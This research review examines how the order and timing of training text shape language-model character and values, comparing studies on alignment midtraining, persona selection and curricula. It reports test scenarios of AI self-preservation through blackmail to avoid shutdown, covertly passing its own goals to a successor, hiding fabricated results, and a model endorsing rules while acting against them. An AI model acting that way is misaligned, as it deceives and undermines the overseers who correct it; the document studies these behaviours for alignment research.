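The toy model of facts and consequences can be adapted to show what this might do. Let d be how strongly the network has stored the description of a trait, s how strongly it treats the assistant as the character described, and m the strength of a habit of showing the trait that is unconnected to any character. The network shows the trait with strength m + sd, and training on examples pushes that sum towards 1.

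Suppose the descriptions come first, so that d is 1, and the examples then cover five of the character's traits. Each trait has its own m, but all five share s, so s grows five times as fast as each m and ends at about 0.83, with each m at 0.17. The network will then show a sixth trait, which it knows only from the descriptions, with a strength of 0.83. If the examples come first, d is 0 and s doesn't change. Each m grows to 1, which leaves no error to correct when the descriptions arrive, so the sixth trait doesn't appear.

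The five practised traits look the same in both orders, so an experiment that tested only those traits would find no effect of order, even if order had a large effect on everything else.

### The same examples after different documents

The experiment on ship dispatchers provides the clearest evidence that earlier documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Baines and colleagues midtrained one model on the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on the same 8,192 examples, which were consistent with either following the charter or maximising profit. When the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second took the profitable option 92% of the time.

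The effect was easy to undo. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the first figure to 13% and the second to 46%. This isn't necessarily a problem for the persona selection model. Suppose a charter-follower takes the profitable option in one conflict out of 20, and a profit-seeker does so in 19 out of 20. Each example that favours profit then multiplies the odds of a profit-seeker by 19, so ten multiply them by about six trillion. The ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

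It is harder to explain why the model that had switched to seeking profit still claimed in conversation to prefer rules. If training had selected a profit-seeking character, what the model said in conversation should have changed too. Marks and colleagues partly allow for this, since they don't expect the Assistant to be one coherent character in every context. But the more the character can vary between contexts, the less the theory predicts about its behaviour in any one of them.

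The toy model's main prediction concerns traits that the examples leave out, and Baines and colleagues tested something similar. Their fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models followed those five reliably whether or not they had trained on the charter documents. Training on the documents raised the rate at which models followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model.

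Even this modest gain came partly from worked examples of dispatchers applying the charter, which many of the documents contained. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing clauses with the same amount of plain description, the gain shrank in both models. In another setting, they wrote documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on four of its rules made the models follow the other four less often than before. That result concerns a language rather than a character, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if training on some rules helped the models follow the rest.

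The effect also depended on the training method. The charter documents increased charter-following in a Gemma 4 model by 34% relative to the control with supervised examples, and by 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the charter documents and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

These experiments changed the documents and kept the order of the stages fixed. The control runs used the same amount of unrelated text, so the results can't be due to extra training alone. However, most conditions were run with a single seed. Baines and colleagues credit Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) with first showing that such documents can improve a model's behaviour in cases its fine-tuning doesn't cover. Li and colleagues' method, model spec midtraining, puts the descriptions before the examples.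 It is named after the model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its assistant should behave.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic uses the same order of stages for Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then trained the models on ordinary conversations. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

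The benefit also lasted when the researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions that had trained on the documents stayed ahead of the one that hadn't throughout the process. This comparison shows the value of adding the documents, but it can't show whether they would have worked as well after the conversations.

A separate set of experiments varied what the example replies contained. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 replies in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced that rate only to 15%. When the replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 replies.

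The persona selection model offers an explanation. Many characters might pass up a chance to sabotage a rival, some because they didn't notice it and others because they were afraid of being caught. Far fewer would also explain thoughtfully why sabotage is wrong, so a reply that gives reasons is stronger evidence about the character. The same argument would explain why three million tokens of advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of replies to dilemmas like those in the tests.

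But the models only partly applied the documents' description of Claude to themselves. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the gap remained even in the released model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Minder and colleagues call it persona binding when a model applies what it has learned about a character to the speaker whose words it is producing. They found that their value reflections helped less when post-training didn't match the character from pretraining.

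An assistant can also take on traits from characters who are not AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which people who help others turn harmful after an insult. The resulting assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then, after a rude message, recommended bypassing the breaker. However, the stories appeared in the assistant's replies in the training data, so the model was trained to write such characters as well as being exposed to descriptions of them.

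### Whether the character matters at all

The main objection to the persona selection model is that it could explain almost any result. Another commenter on the post argued that if insecure code had not made models harmful, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately insecure, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file without being asked to. The commenter accepted that it would be harder to explain both the bird-name result and its opposite, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

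This objection matters most when researchers have seen a result and must then judge which traits tend to go together in pretraining text. Invented characters avoid the problem because the researchers write the documents and know beforehand which traits each character has. The theory has a mixed record on such tests. The dispatchers' motives matched its prediction, but the undemonstrated clauses appeared only weakly.

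A simpler explanation is that descriptions make a behaviour easier to learn, whoever they describe. Hundreds of statements about words that begin with vowels could make that pattern more prominent in the network, so that the model learns it sooner in later training. GPT-4o would then pick up Axolotl's habit quickly whether or not it concluded that it was Axolotl. This fits the later rounds of training, in which the habit grew stronger while the model became less likely to give Axolotl's name. It doesn't explain why the model gave that name more often at first.

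OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, provides stronger support for this explanation. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. The models were about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

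On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. But on five of seven conversational tests, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs and the one that had read about badly behaved AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model on all seven. On one test, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. When tested as agents, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment failures more salient, which could have helped the models learn good behaviour from later training.

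If the models had been adopting the characters they read about, the bad examples should have done harm. The models may not have adopted them because nothing in the later training, which covered mathematics, coding and similar tasks, connected the assistant to the AIs in the documents. Anthropic's documents, by contrast, were often about Claude by name, and its later training included conversations in Claude's voice. This might explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's study and faded in the other, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

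| Study | Stages in order | Comparison | What the comparison changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Out-of-Context Abduction* | Descriptions, then vowel examples | No descriptions | Amount of text |
| Baines and colleagues | Charter documents, general chat, dispatch examples | Profit documents or unrelated text | Content of the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents and stories, conversations, then in some runs reinforcement learning | No documents or stories | Amount of text |
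| OpenAI | Documents about good AIs, then reasoning training | Documents about bad AIs, or none | Content or amount of text |

None of these comparisons reversed the order of the stages. The results with the dispatchers also don't rule out the simpler explanation, because documents about a charter could make the charter the easiest pattern to find in ambiguous examples, even if the model doesn't identify with anyone.

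A second trait would help separate the two explanations. Suppose Axolotl is described as using words that begin with vowels and ending every reply with a remark about the tide, but the examples show only the vowel habit. If the model starts mentioning the tide, it has probably connected its own replies to the character. A control model's descriptions would assign the two habits to different chatbots, so any remarks that came merely from training on text about tides would be equally common in both models. Repeating the experiment with the examples before the descriptions would test the effect of order. If the toy model is right, tide remarks due to the character should disappear, while the vowel habit should remain.

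### Behaviour first, self-description second

Some developers train the behaviour first. *Open Character Training* (2025) first trained small open models to reply in the style of a chosen character, then fine-tuned them on 12,000 transcripts in which the models reflected on themselves or talked to copies of themselves. The researchers consider these transcripts useful because they contain information about the character that ordinary replies are unlikely to reveal.

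This arrangement avoids one weakness of putting descriptions first, that the model may forget them. After seven rounds of vowel training, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than at the start, and some self-descriptive text at the end would probably have restored the name. But the model would then be repeating what it had just read, so its answer would no longer show whether it could have worked out who it was from its behaviour.

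## Whether text about AI should come early or late in training

In the experiments on descriptions and examples, the researchers added documents about the assistant after general pretraining. A developer could instead mix them in from the first step. Two studies from 2026 compared these options and reached different conclusions. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the very end worked about as well as documents spread throughout training. Minder and colleagues found that the text had a large effect on how a model handled moral dilemmas when it was introduced early, but almost no effect when it was added late. Both studies measured dispositions, such as which of two actions a model picks, not what it knows about its identity or situation.

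### The same kind of document at three points

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions, a tempting misaligned one and an aligned one. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. For 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, the researchers also had language models write thousands of articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well.

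When spread throughout training, these documents reduced the rate of misaligned choices in base models from 45% to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

The researchers then tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short final stage after it. They describe the final stage as the last 1% of training, although its one billion tokens are closer to 0.2% of the total. They also ran each schedule with documents about AIs that behave badly. Every model then had the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents.

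| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Good documents: base model | Good documents: assistant | Bad documents: base model | Bad documents: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

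In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions. After post-training, models scored 13.2% with good documents throughout training and 15.2% with good documents in the final stage, which took one eleventh as much synthetic text (lower scores are better). That gap is too small to mean much, since the standard errors across eight versions of the prompt were 1.5 and 0.7 points. When a system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the scores were almost the same, at 9.3% and 9.4%. The researchers also trained models on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. Without a system prompt, these models scored 15.6% with good documents throughout training and 11.9% with good documents in the final stage. Adding the same system prompt reversed the order, with scores of 7.3% and 12.4%.

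The midtraining and final-stage runs used the same amount of synthetic text, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. The final-stage run did nine points better. But the synthetic text made up 1% of the text in midtraining and half in the final stage, so its concentration may have mattered as much as its timing.

The strangest result was that bad documents shown late in training made the finished assistant worse than one that had never seen them, while bad documents spread throughout training made it better. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour early on is easier to correct in post-training. That can't fully explain the result, because the improvement began before post-training. The model's rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still seeing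 the same proportion of bad documents. The researchers have no clear explanation.

### Values from the start

Minder and colleagues inserted reflections written in the assistant's voice into web documents. A language model wrote one for each of 51.4 million documents. An automatic classifier had flagged half of the documents' text as harmful. The reflections express a constitution of 35 principles, average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

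An early model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, a late model only in the closing stage, a third model at both points, and a control model on none. All four then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's replies expressed the same principles. The early and late models had trained on the same reflections and web text, though the late model trained on the annotated documents a second time as context for the reflections.

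The main test used two-choice dilemmas with at least one risky action. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The training text did not target these scenarios. The researchers found that only 43% of the dilemmas' existing risk labels were clearly correct, and kept only those dilemmas. In a second test, the model had to pick the one action out of four that fitted the constitution.

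The researchers ran the comparison at two scales. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the early model made risky choices about 4 percentage points less often than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points. On the hardest constitution questions, the early model's lead grew from about 7 points to 14.

On the dilemmas, the early model beat the control by almost the same margin as it beat the late model, about 2 points at the first scale and 18 at the second. Late reflections therefore did nothing to reduce risky choices at either scale. However, the late model resisted jailbreaks as well as the early one, or slightly better, at both scales. The control did best on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human attempts to modify it.

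Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after post-training on conversations. At the larger scale, it led the control on the dilemmas by 2.8 points before post-training and 18.2 points after. The conversations also had to match the reflections. When the researchers kept the same user prompts but used the original replies, which did not express the constitution, the early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas. Changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn made little difference. The early reflections seem to have had little effect on the model's choices by themselves, but to have prepared it to learn more from suitable conversations.

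Models with early reflections kept that advantage after further training on 60,000 examples about chemistry, although every model did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution questions. Resistance to harmful requests was much less durable. On one set of plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data restored resistance in every model.

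### Later starts and smaller datasets

Text about AI can also be introduced partway through training, rather than throughout the run or only in the last stage. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and began adding safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. The safety text included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and harmful passages with a warning tag inserted. Before these additions began, the models trained only on safe text, as a fourth model did for the whole run.

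The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the replies. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that had seen only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20% gave the best results. The researchers also tried generating several candidate continuations and discarding those most likely to lead to the warning tag. With this method, starting at 0% usually worked best, perhaps because the model had learned to predict the tag more reliably from longer exposure.

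Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a later start also meant less safety text. They argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of text. But the same pattern would appear if the ideal amount were somewhere between none and the maximum. Every model that received the safety text also kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the study compares longer and shorter exposures and can't show whether the effect of early safety text would have lasted without later reinforcement.

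A similar question is whether to include data in pretraining that developers normally save for fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset. Compared with fine-tuning alone, early exposure lowered the loss on unseen text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The benefit grew with model size. In a separate test on translation into Japanese, the benefit rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers removed Japanese from the rest of the pretraining text, so early exposure helps most with material that is otherwise scarce.

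With a smaller dataset of 30 million music tokens, introducing the data in the last 20 billion of 200 billion pretraining tokens worked better than mixing it in from the start. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting from too much repetition. That explanation seems incomplete, because the late mixture, at 1% music, and one of the mixtures they tried from the start, at 0.1%, both contained 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes through the dataset.

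These experiments measured knowledge of a subject, so they are only indirect evidence about an assistant's character. But they suggest that whether text about AI should come early or late could depend on how much of it a developer has. A company's documents about one new assistant might run to tens of millions of tokens, far fewer than the 5.5 billion that Tice and colleagues spread through training.

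The effect of a small amount of late text can also fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the advantage was gone. The documents totaled about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the late text in the study by Tice and colleagues, so the effect of a larger amount might not fade as quickly.

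### Explaining the disagreement

Unequal amounts of text can't explain why the two main studies disagree. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the early run had eleven times as much synthetic text as the late ones but only matched the final stage. With equal amounts, it would presumably have done no better, and the result would have been further from that of Minder and colleagues. Much of the extra text may have been unnecessary, since the base models typically reached their final rate of misaligned choices early in midtraining. Baines and colleagues also found that large increases in midtraining text, up to a billion tokens, affected their ship dispatchers' choices less than changes to the fine-tuning examples did.

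The learning rate is not a convincing explanation either, because Tice and colleagues raised it again for each late stage, to 75% of its original peak. By their published settings, the average step in those stages was roughly 70% of the average in pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' late run, the rate fell steadily to zero, so the average step was about half the usual size. That might have weakened the reflections' effect, but they still made the model as resistant to jailbreaks as the early run did.

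Recency explains some of the results. It fits the large effect of late documents on base models and the late model's resistance to jailbreaks. But developers need to know how much of an effect remains in the finished assistant. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices by 4 points in the model that saw good documents throughout training, 18 points in the model that saw them only in midtraining, and 14 points in the model that saw them in the final stage. Early text therefore lost less of its effect, as Minder and colleagues would expect, and more post-training might have left it with a clearly larger effect than late text. However, when Tice and colleagues trained their assistants on another 728 million tokens of ordinary questions and code, the rates of misaligned choices generally stayed the same.

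The similarity between the tests and the training text explains more. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs facing the same sort of dilemma as in the test questions, often considering the bad option before rejecting it. The researchers also tried fiction in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well. OpenAI's documents about good and bad AIs likewise had their clearest effect on questions that resembled them.

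The same pattern appears in the late model of Minder and colleagues. Many of the reflections responded to harmful text, and late reflections helped against harmful requests. Few reflections probably resembled the risk dilemmas, where late reflections did not help. Both studies may therefore show that late text changes a model's behaviour mainly in situations like those the text describes. They don't settle whether early text generalises further, because Tice and colleagues tried the fiction only in midtraining. Similarity between the training text and the test also doesn't explain why late reflections did little to improve answers to the constitution questions, which tested the principles that the reflections cited.

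Differences in post-training could explain much of the rest. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests from users, while their documents and tests concerned deception and power-seeking. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, the early model's large lead on the dilemmas depended on conversations that matched the reflections. Their results therefore give little reason to expect a large early advantage under the conditions Tice and colleagues tested.

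The role of model size is harder to judge. The early advantage on the dilemmas grew between the two scales that Minder and colleagues tested, but the amount of training text and the number of documents with reflections also grew, both fivefold. If size alone increased the advantage, it should have been larger still in the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, where it was close to zero. The early advantage might instead shrink with size, if late text is weak mainly in small models. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining documents had no effect on the choices of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, at any amount up to 50 million tokens, but did affect models with 12 billion or more.

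Chance could also explain some of these differences. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, for about $35,000, and their error bars reflect only variation in prompt wording. The confidence intervals of Minder and colleagues cover variation between test items but not between training runs. Their model with reflections at both points also did well on the dilemmas, but it isn't independent confirmation because it branched off from the early model shortly before the end of pretraining, just as the late model branched off from the control. A 19-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, but the 2-point gap between the whole run and the final stage could easily be due to chance.

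On present evidence, a developer who wants particular conduct in foreseeable situations can add text about it late in training, as long as there is enough of it. Starting early may be worth the expense for values that should carry over to unfamiliar situations, but only if post-training matches the early text. Researchers could test this by training four base models, with each kind of text placed early in one and late in another, and giving each model both kinds of post-training. With three seeds per base model, the experiment would cost roughly $420,000 at the prices Tice and colleagues paid.

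### From dispositions to beliefs

A model's conduct can change because its beliefs about itself have changed, or for other reasons. The documents about AI conduct are the better evidence of self-inference. They describe AIs in the third person, while in the test the base model is told that it is an AI and asked to choose. For the documents to improve its choices, the model has to apply a description of AIs to the role it has been given. We would also expect this from the persona selection model.

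However, the documents could have taught the model that responsible-sounding options usually follow such dilemmas, whoever is choosing. Posing the same dilemmas to a human character would test this. If misaligned choices fell just as much, the model would have learned something about dilemmas rather than about AIs specifically. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test, using stories about a virtuous entity known only by a special token. A model prompted to act as that entity chose fewer misaligned actions than an ordinary base model. But its other training text had also been filtered to remove discussion of AI, and that filtering alone lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

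The filtered models show the risk of inferring a model's beliefs from its choices. Without added documents, the filtered base model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one, as if it thought better of AIs. But on personality questions, it gave more answers that indicated narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had little idea how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. A model that knows less about AI can therefore appear to do better on one test and worse on another.

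The reflections used by Minder and colleagues require less inference from the model. Each one follows a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies, so pretraining already gives the model practice in speaking as the assistant. This practice seems to matter, because in tests at the smaller scale, third-person reflections left the model close to the control on the constitution questions. If the benefit came from the model learning facts about an assistant and applying them to itself, the change of grammatical person should have mattered less.

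One of their experiments comes closer to measuring knowledge. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that would normally lead the assistant to cite it. Averaged over five articles, the early model still did so at 21% of its usual rate, while the control never did. The early model was therefore using something it could have learned only from the reflections. But it may have been continuing a familiar way of speaking without believing that the constitution was its own, much as the ship-dispatcher models could endorse a charter and then ignore it.

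The models that Minder and colleagues released could support a much more direct test. About 10% of the reflections mention one of five facts about the assistant's identity, such as its name, its laboratory or a university. The post-training conversations contain three such facts, including that the assistant's name is Cato. The researchers abandoned a plan to test what the models learned from these facts, but the facts are still in the training data.

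Researchers could now ask the early and late models for any of the five facts that the conversations leave out. If a model could name its university, they could also ask it which country its developers work in. This is the easier kind of two-hop question because only the fact about the model is new. A model this small should be allowed to write out its reasoning. The early and late models saw the same reflections, so a consistent difference between them over several training runs would be direct evidence that timing affects what a model can infer about itself.

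## Curricula, repetition and recency

Text about AI makes up a small part of most training runs, and experimenters can also reorder the rest. Experiments that do this measure prediction loss, grammar, benchmark scores or recall of invented facts. They give an idea of how large the effects of order can be and what those effects depend on, though none measures what a model infers about itself.

### Sorting a whole run

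Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in four orders. Every run used the same 2,048-token pieces of text, once each. One order was random. The others sorted the pieces from lowest to highest score on the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

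Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one grammatical test by about 9 percentage points, averaged over the five model sizes. The test concerns sentences in which a word like "what" stands in for a missing object. The gain was largest in models of 14 to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases like "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by age had no consistent effect.

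Sorting the data may have helped the small models mainly because long training in random order harmed them. In the random runs, their loss began to rise late in training, and a few directions came to dominate the weights of their output layer. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. The problem affected models of up to 160 million parameters and had largely disappeared at 410 million. When Elgaar and Amiri compared random order with sorting by verb variety at one billion parameters, the differences were again small.

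The gains are also hard to attribute to difficulty, because sorting the text by a linguistic score also sorts it by source. Ordering by word frequency put more computer code near the start, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages near the end. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage in a small model, so the direction matters, but the reversal also changed which sources came last in training. Large differences appeared in only a few of the grammatical tests, so some of them could be due to chance.

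Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues tested more kinds of curriculum in *Beyond Random Sampling*, training over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens with six measures of difficulty and three ways of moving from easy to hard text. Run length could affect the results of such comparisons. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiment, the four orders looked much alike after 10 to 60 billion tokens, and the clearest differences appeared only towards 300 billion.

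### Putting the best data last

Curricula have often disappointed, and the reason is clearer in larger models. Developers who sort text by quality usually put the best text last, when the learning rate is lowest. If the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the last tenth of the data gets only 1% of the total step size, compared with 10% at a constant rate.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested the effect of data order on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. At a constant learning rate, putting the best text last gave a clearly lower loss than random order. The advantage shrank as they made the learning rate decay longer or steeper, and eventually became negligible.

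A constant rate has its own cost, because large steps leave the weights jittering with the noise from individual batches. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the rate constant and averaged the weights from six late points in training, which smooths out much of the noise. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Learning rate | Random order | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.1 | 49.7 |
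| Constant, then decay to near zero | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.9 | 51.0 |

The differences are small, and a better benchmark score doesn't always come with a lower loss. Under cosine decay, the sorted run had the better score but the worse loss. *Puro-2B* (2026) nevertheless applied the method to a two-billion-parameter model, continuing its training on sorted data at a constant learning rate and then releasing the average of six checkpoints.

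*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs on a similar question. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, starting to mix the mathematics into the web text earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end worked best.

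Results were best when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematics was introduced and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the decay started, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics. Changing the learning-rate schedule could likewise reverse the result of a comparison between early and late text about AI.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction in a less controlled test. The developers raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score under cosine decay. They suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new mixture, and that under cosine decay the learning rate was by then too low for it to do so.

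The very end of training may not be the best place for important text, even under a good learning-rate schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. After a constant learning rate or a decay to a tenth of the peak, the models fitted the last batches much too closely. After a decay to zero, they had the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end. Later training overwrote little of what the models learned from those batches, and the learning rate had not yet become too small to be useful.

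*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of measurement to choose where in training to put high-quality data. The researchers trained a series of models, inserting the same high-quality text into a different tenth of each run. The best position was where a finished model had the lowest loss on the ordinary batches from that part of its training. With the AdamW optimiser, they could predict this position before training, and they applied the method to a model with 3.9 billion parameters.

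### How a model gains and loses a fact

Loss averaged over a batch hides what happens to individual facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked such facts step by step. They resumed the pretraining of the open model OLMo and inserted 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. The model saw some passages once, some ten times word for word, and some in ten different wordings. Repetitions of a passage came 100 steps apart.

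The probability the model assigned to a fact rose with each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. The model learned a fact by gaining more at each exposure than it lost before the next. Identical copies produced larger gains than rewordings, but the model forgot them faster, and about a thousand steps after the last exposure the probabilities were roughly equal.

If R is the fraction of the gain that remains, forgetting between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak roughly followed

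R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For identical copies in the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* was about 0.25, so the model lost about a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

Chang and colleagues also tested statements that required the model to combine several sentences from a passage. The probability of these statements rose the least, but it also generally fell more slowly. This was the experiment's closest test of out-of-context reasoning, although the combined sentences always came from the same document.

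Models that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than models that had trained on 170 billion, which counts against one version of the view that the stage of training matters. The models with more training forgot text repeated word for word more slowly, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same constant learning rate.

### Spacing and batch size

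The benefit of spreading out repetitions depends on when the model has to recall the fact. Suppose each exposure closes 30% of the gap between a fact's current strength and the maximum of 1, and that strength halves every 100 steps without an exposure. This is simpler than the forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

One exposure raises the strength from 0 to 0.30. After 100 steps it has fallen to 0.15, and a second exposure raises it to 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.405. Four exposures in quick succession raise it to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. Over 400 steps, three schedules with four exposures each give:

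| Schedule | Strength at step 400 | Average strength over the 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All four at step 0 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| One each at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| All four at step 300 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Massed repetition shortly before the test gives the strongest memory at test time. Spaced repetition gives the strongest memory on average over training, which could matter more if other documents build on the fact throughout training. A network can learn to draw consequences from a fact only while it stores that fact, so text about Pangolin's maker might be more useful spread out than concentrated at the end.

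The example lacks the spacing effect that psychologists study in people, in which spacing also slows later forgetting. When the delay after the last exposure is the same, the massed schedule always leaves more retained. Chang and colleagues always spaced their repeated passages 100 steps apart, so they didn't test whether real networks differ from the example in this respect.

They estimated how long a gap between exposures could be before a model lost everything it had gained. For identical copies of a text in the 7-billion-parameter model, midway through the range of checkpoints they used, extending the forgetting curve to zero gives about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, which is about 17 times the 1,500 steps they observed after the last exposure. They suggest that a model may never learn a fact that recurs less often than a threshold like this, however long training lasts.

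Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the immediate effect of each exposure larger, but it lowered the estimated point of complete forgetting from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Much of this 37-fold drop comes from counting in tokens, because each small batch contains a sixteenth as many. Measured in training steps, the estimate fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

Predictions about other models depend heavily on whether forgetting is measured in steps or tokens. If forgetting in a run like Beam's depended on the number of steps, a fact would have to appear about 19 times at even intervals to stay within the 25,000-step limit, compared with about 230 times if it depended on the number of tokens. The experiment with smaller batches suggests that steps are the better guide, but neither figure is reliable for a model so different from OLMo.

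### Uneven exposure

Facts in real training data don't recur at even intervals, and some appear far more often than others. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this imbalance by training small models on invented biographies, reworded each time a person appeared.

The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Their loss then plateaued before they began to learn facts about particular people. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns needed to look up a fact from a person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

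Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because it could use the common names to learn how to look up facts, but the rarer people then took longer to learn. Starting with a small group and introducing everyone else later worked better, and it increased the total amount the models knew when there were many people to learn about.

The same might be true of chatbots. Frequent text about a few famous ones could teach a network how to look up a chatbot's maker, and the network could then learn about a new chatbot from fewer documents. This is an extrapolation from models with 44 million parameters trained on a single kind of text.

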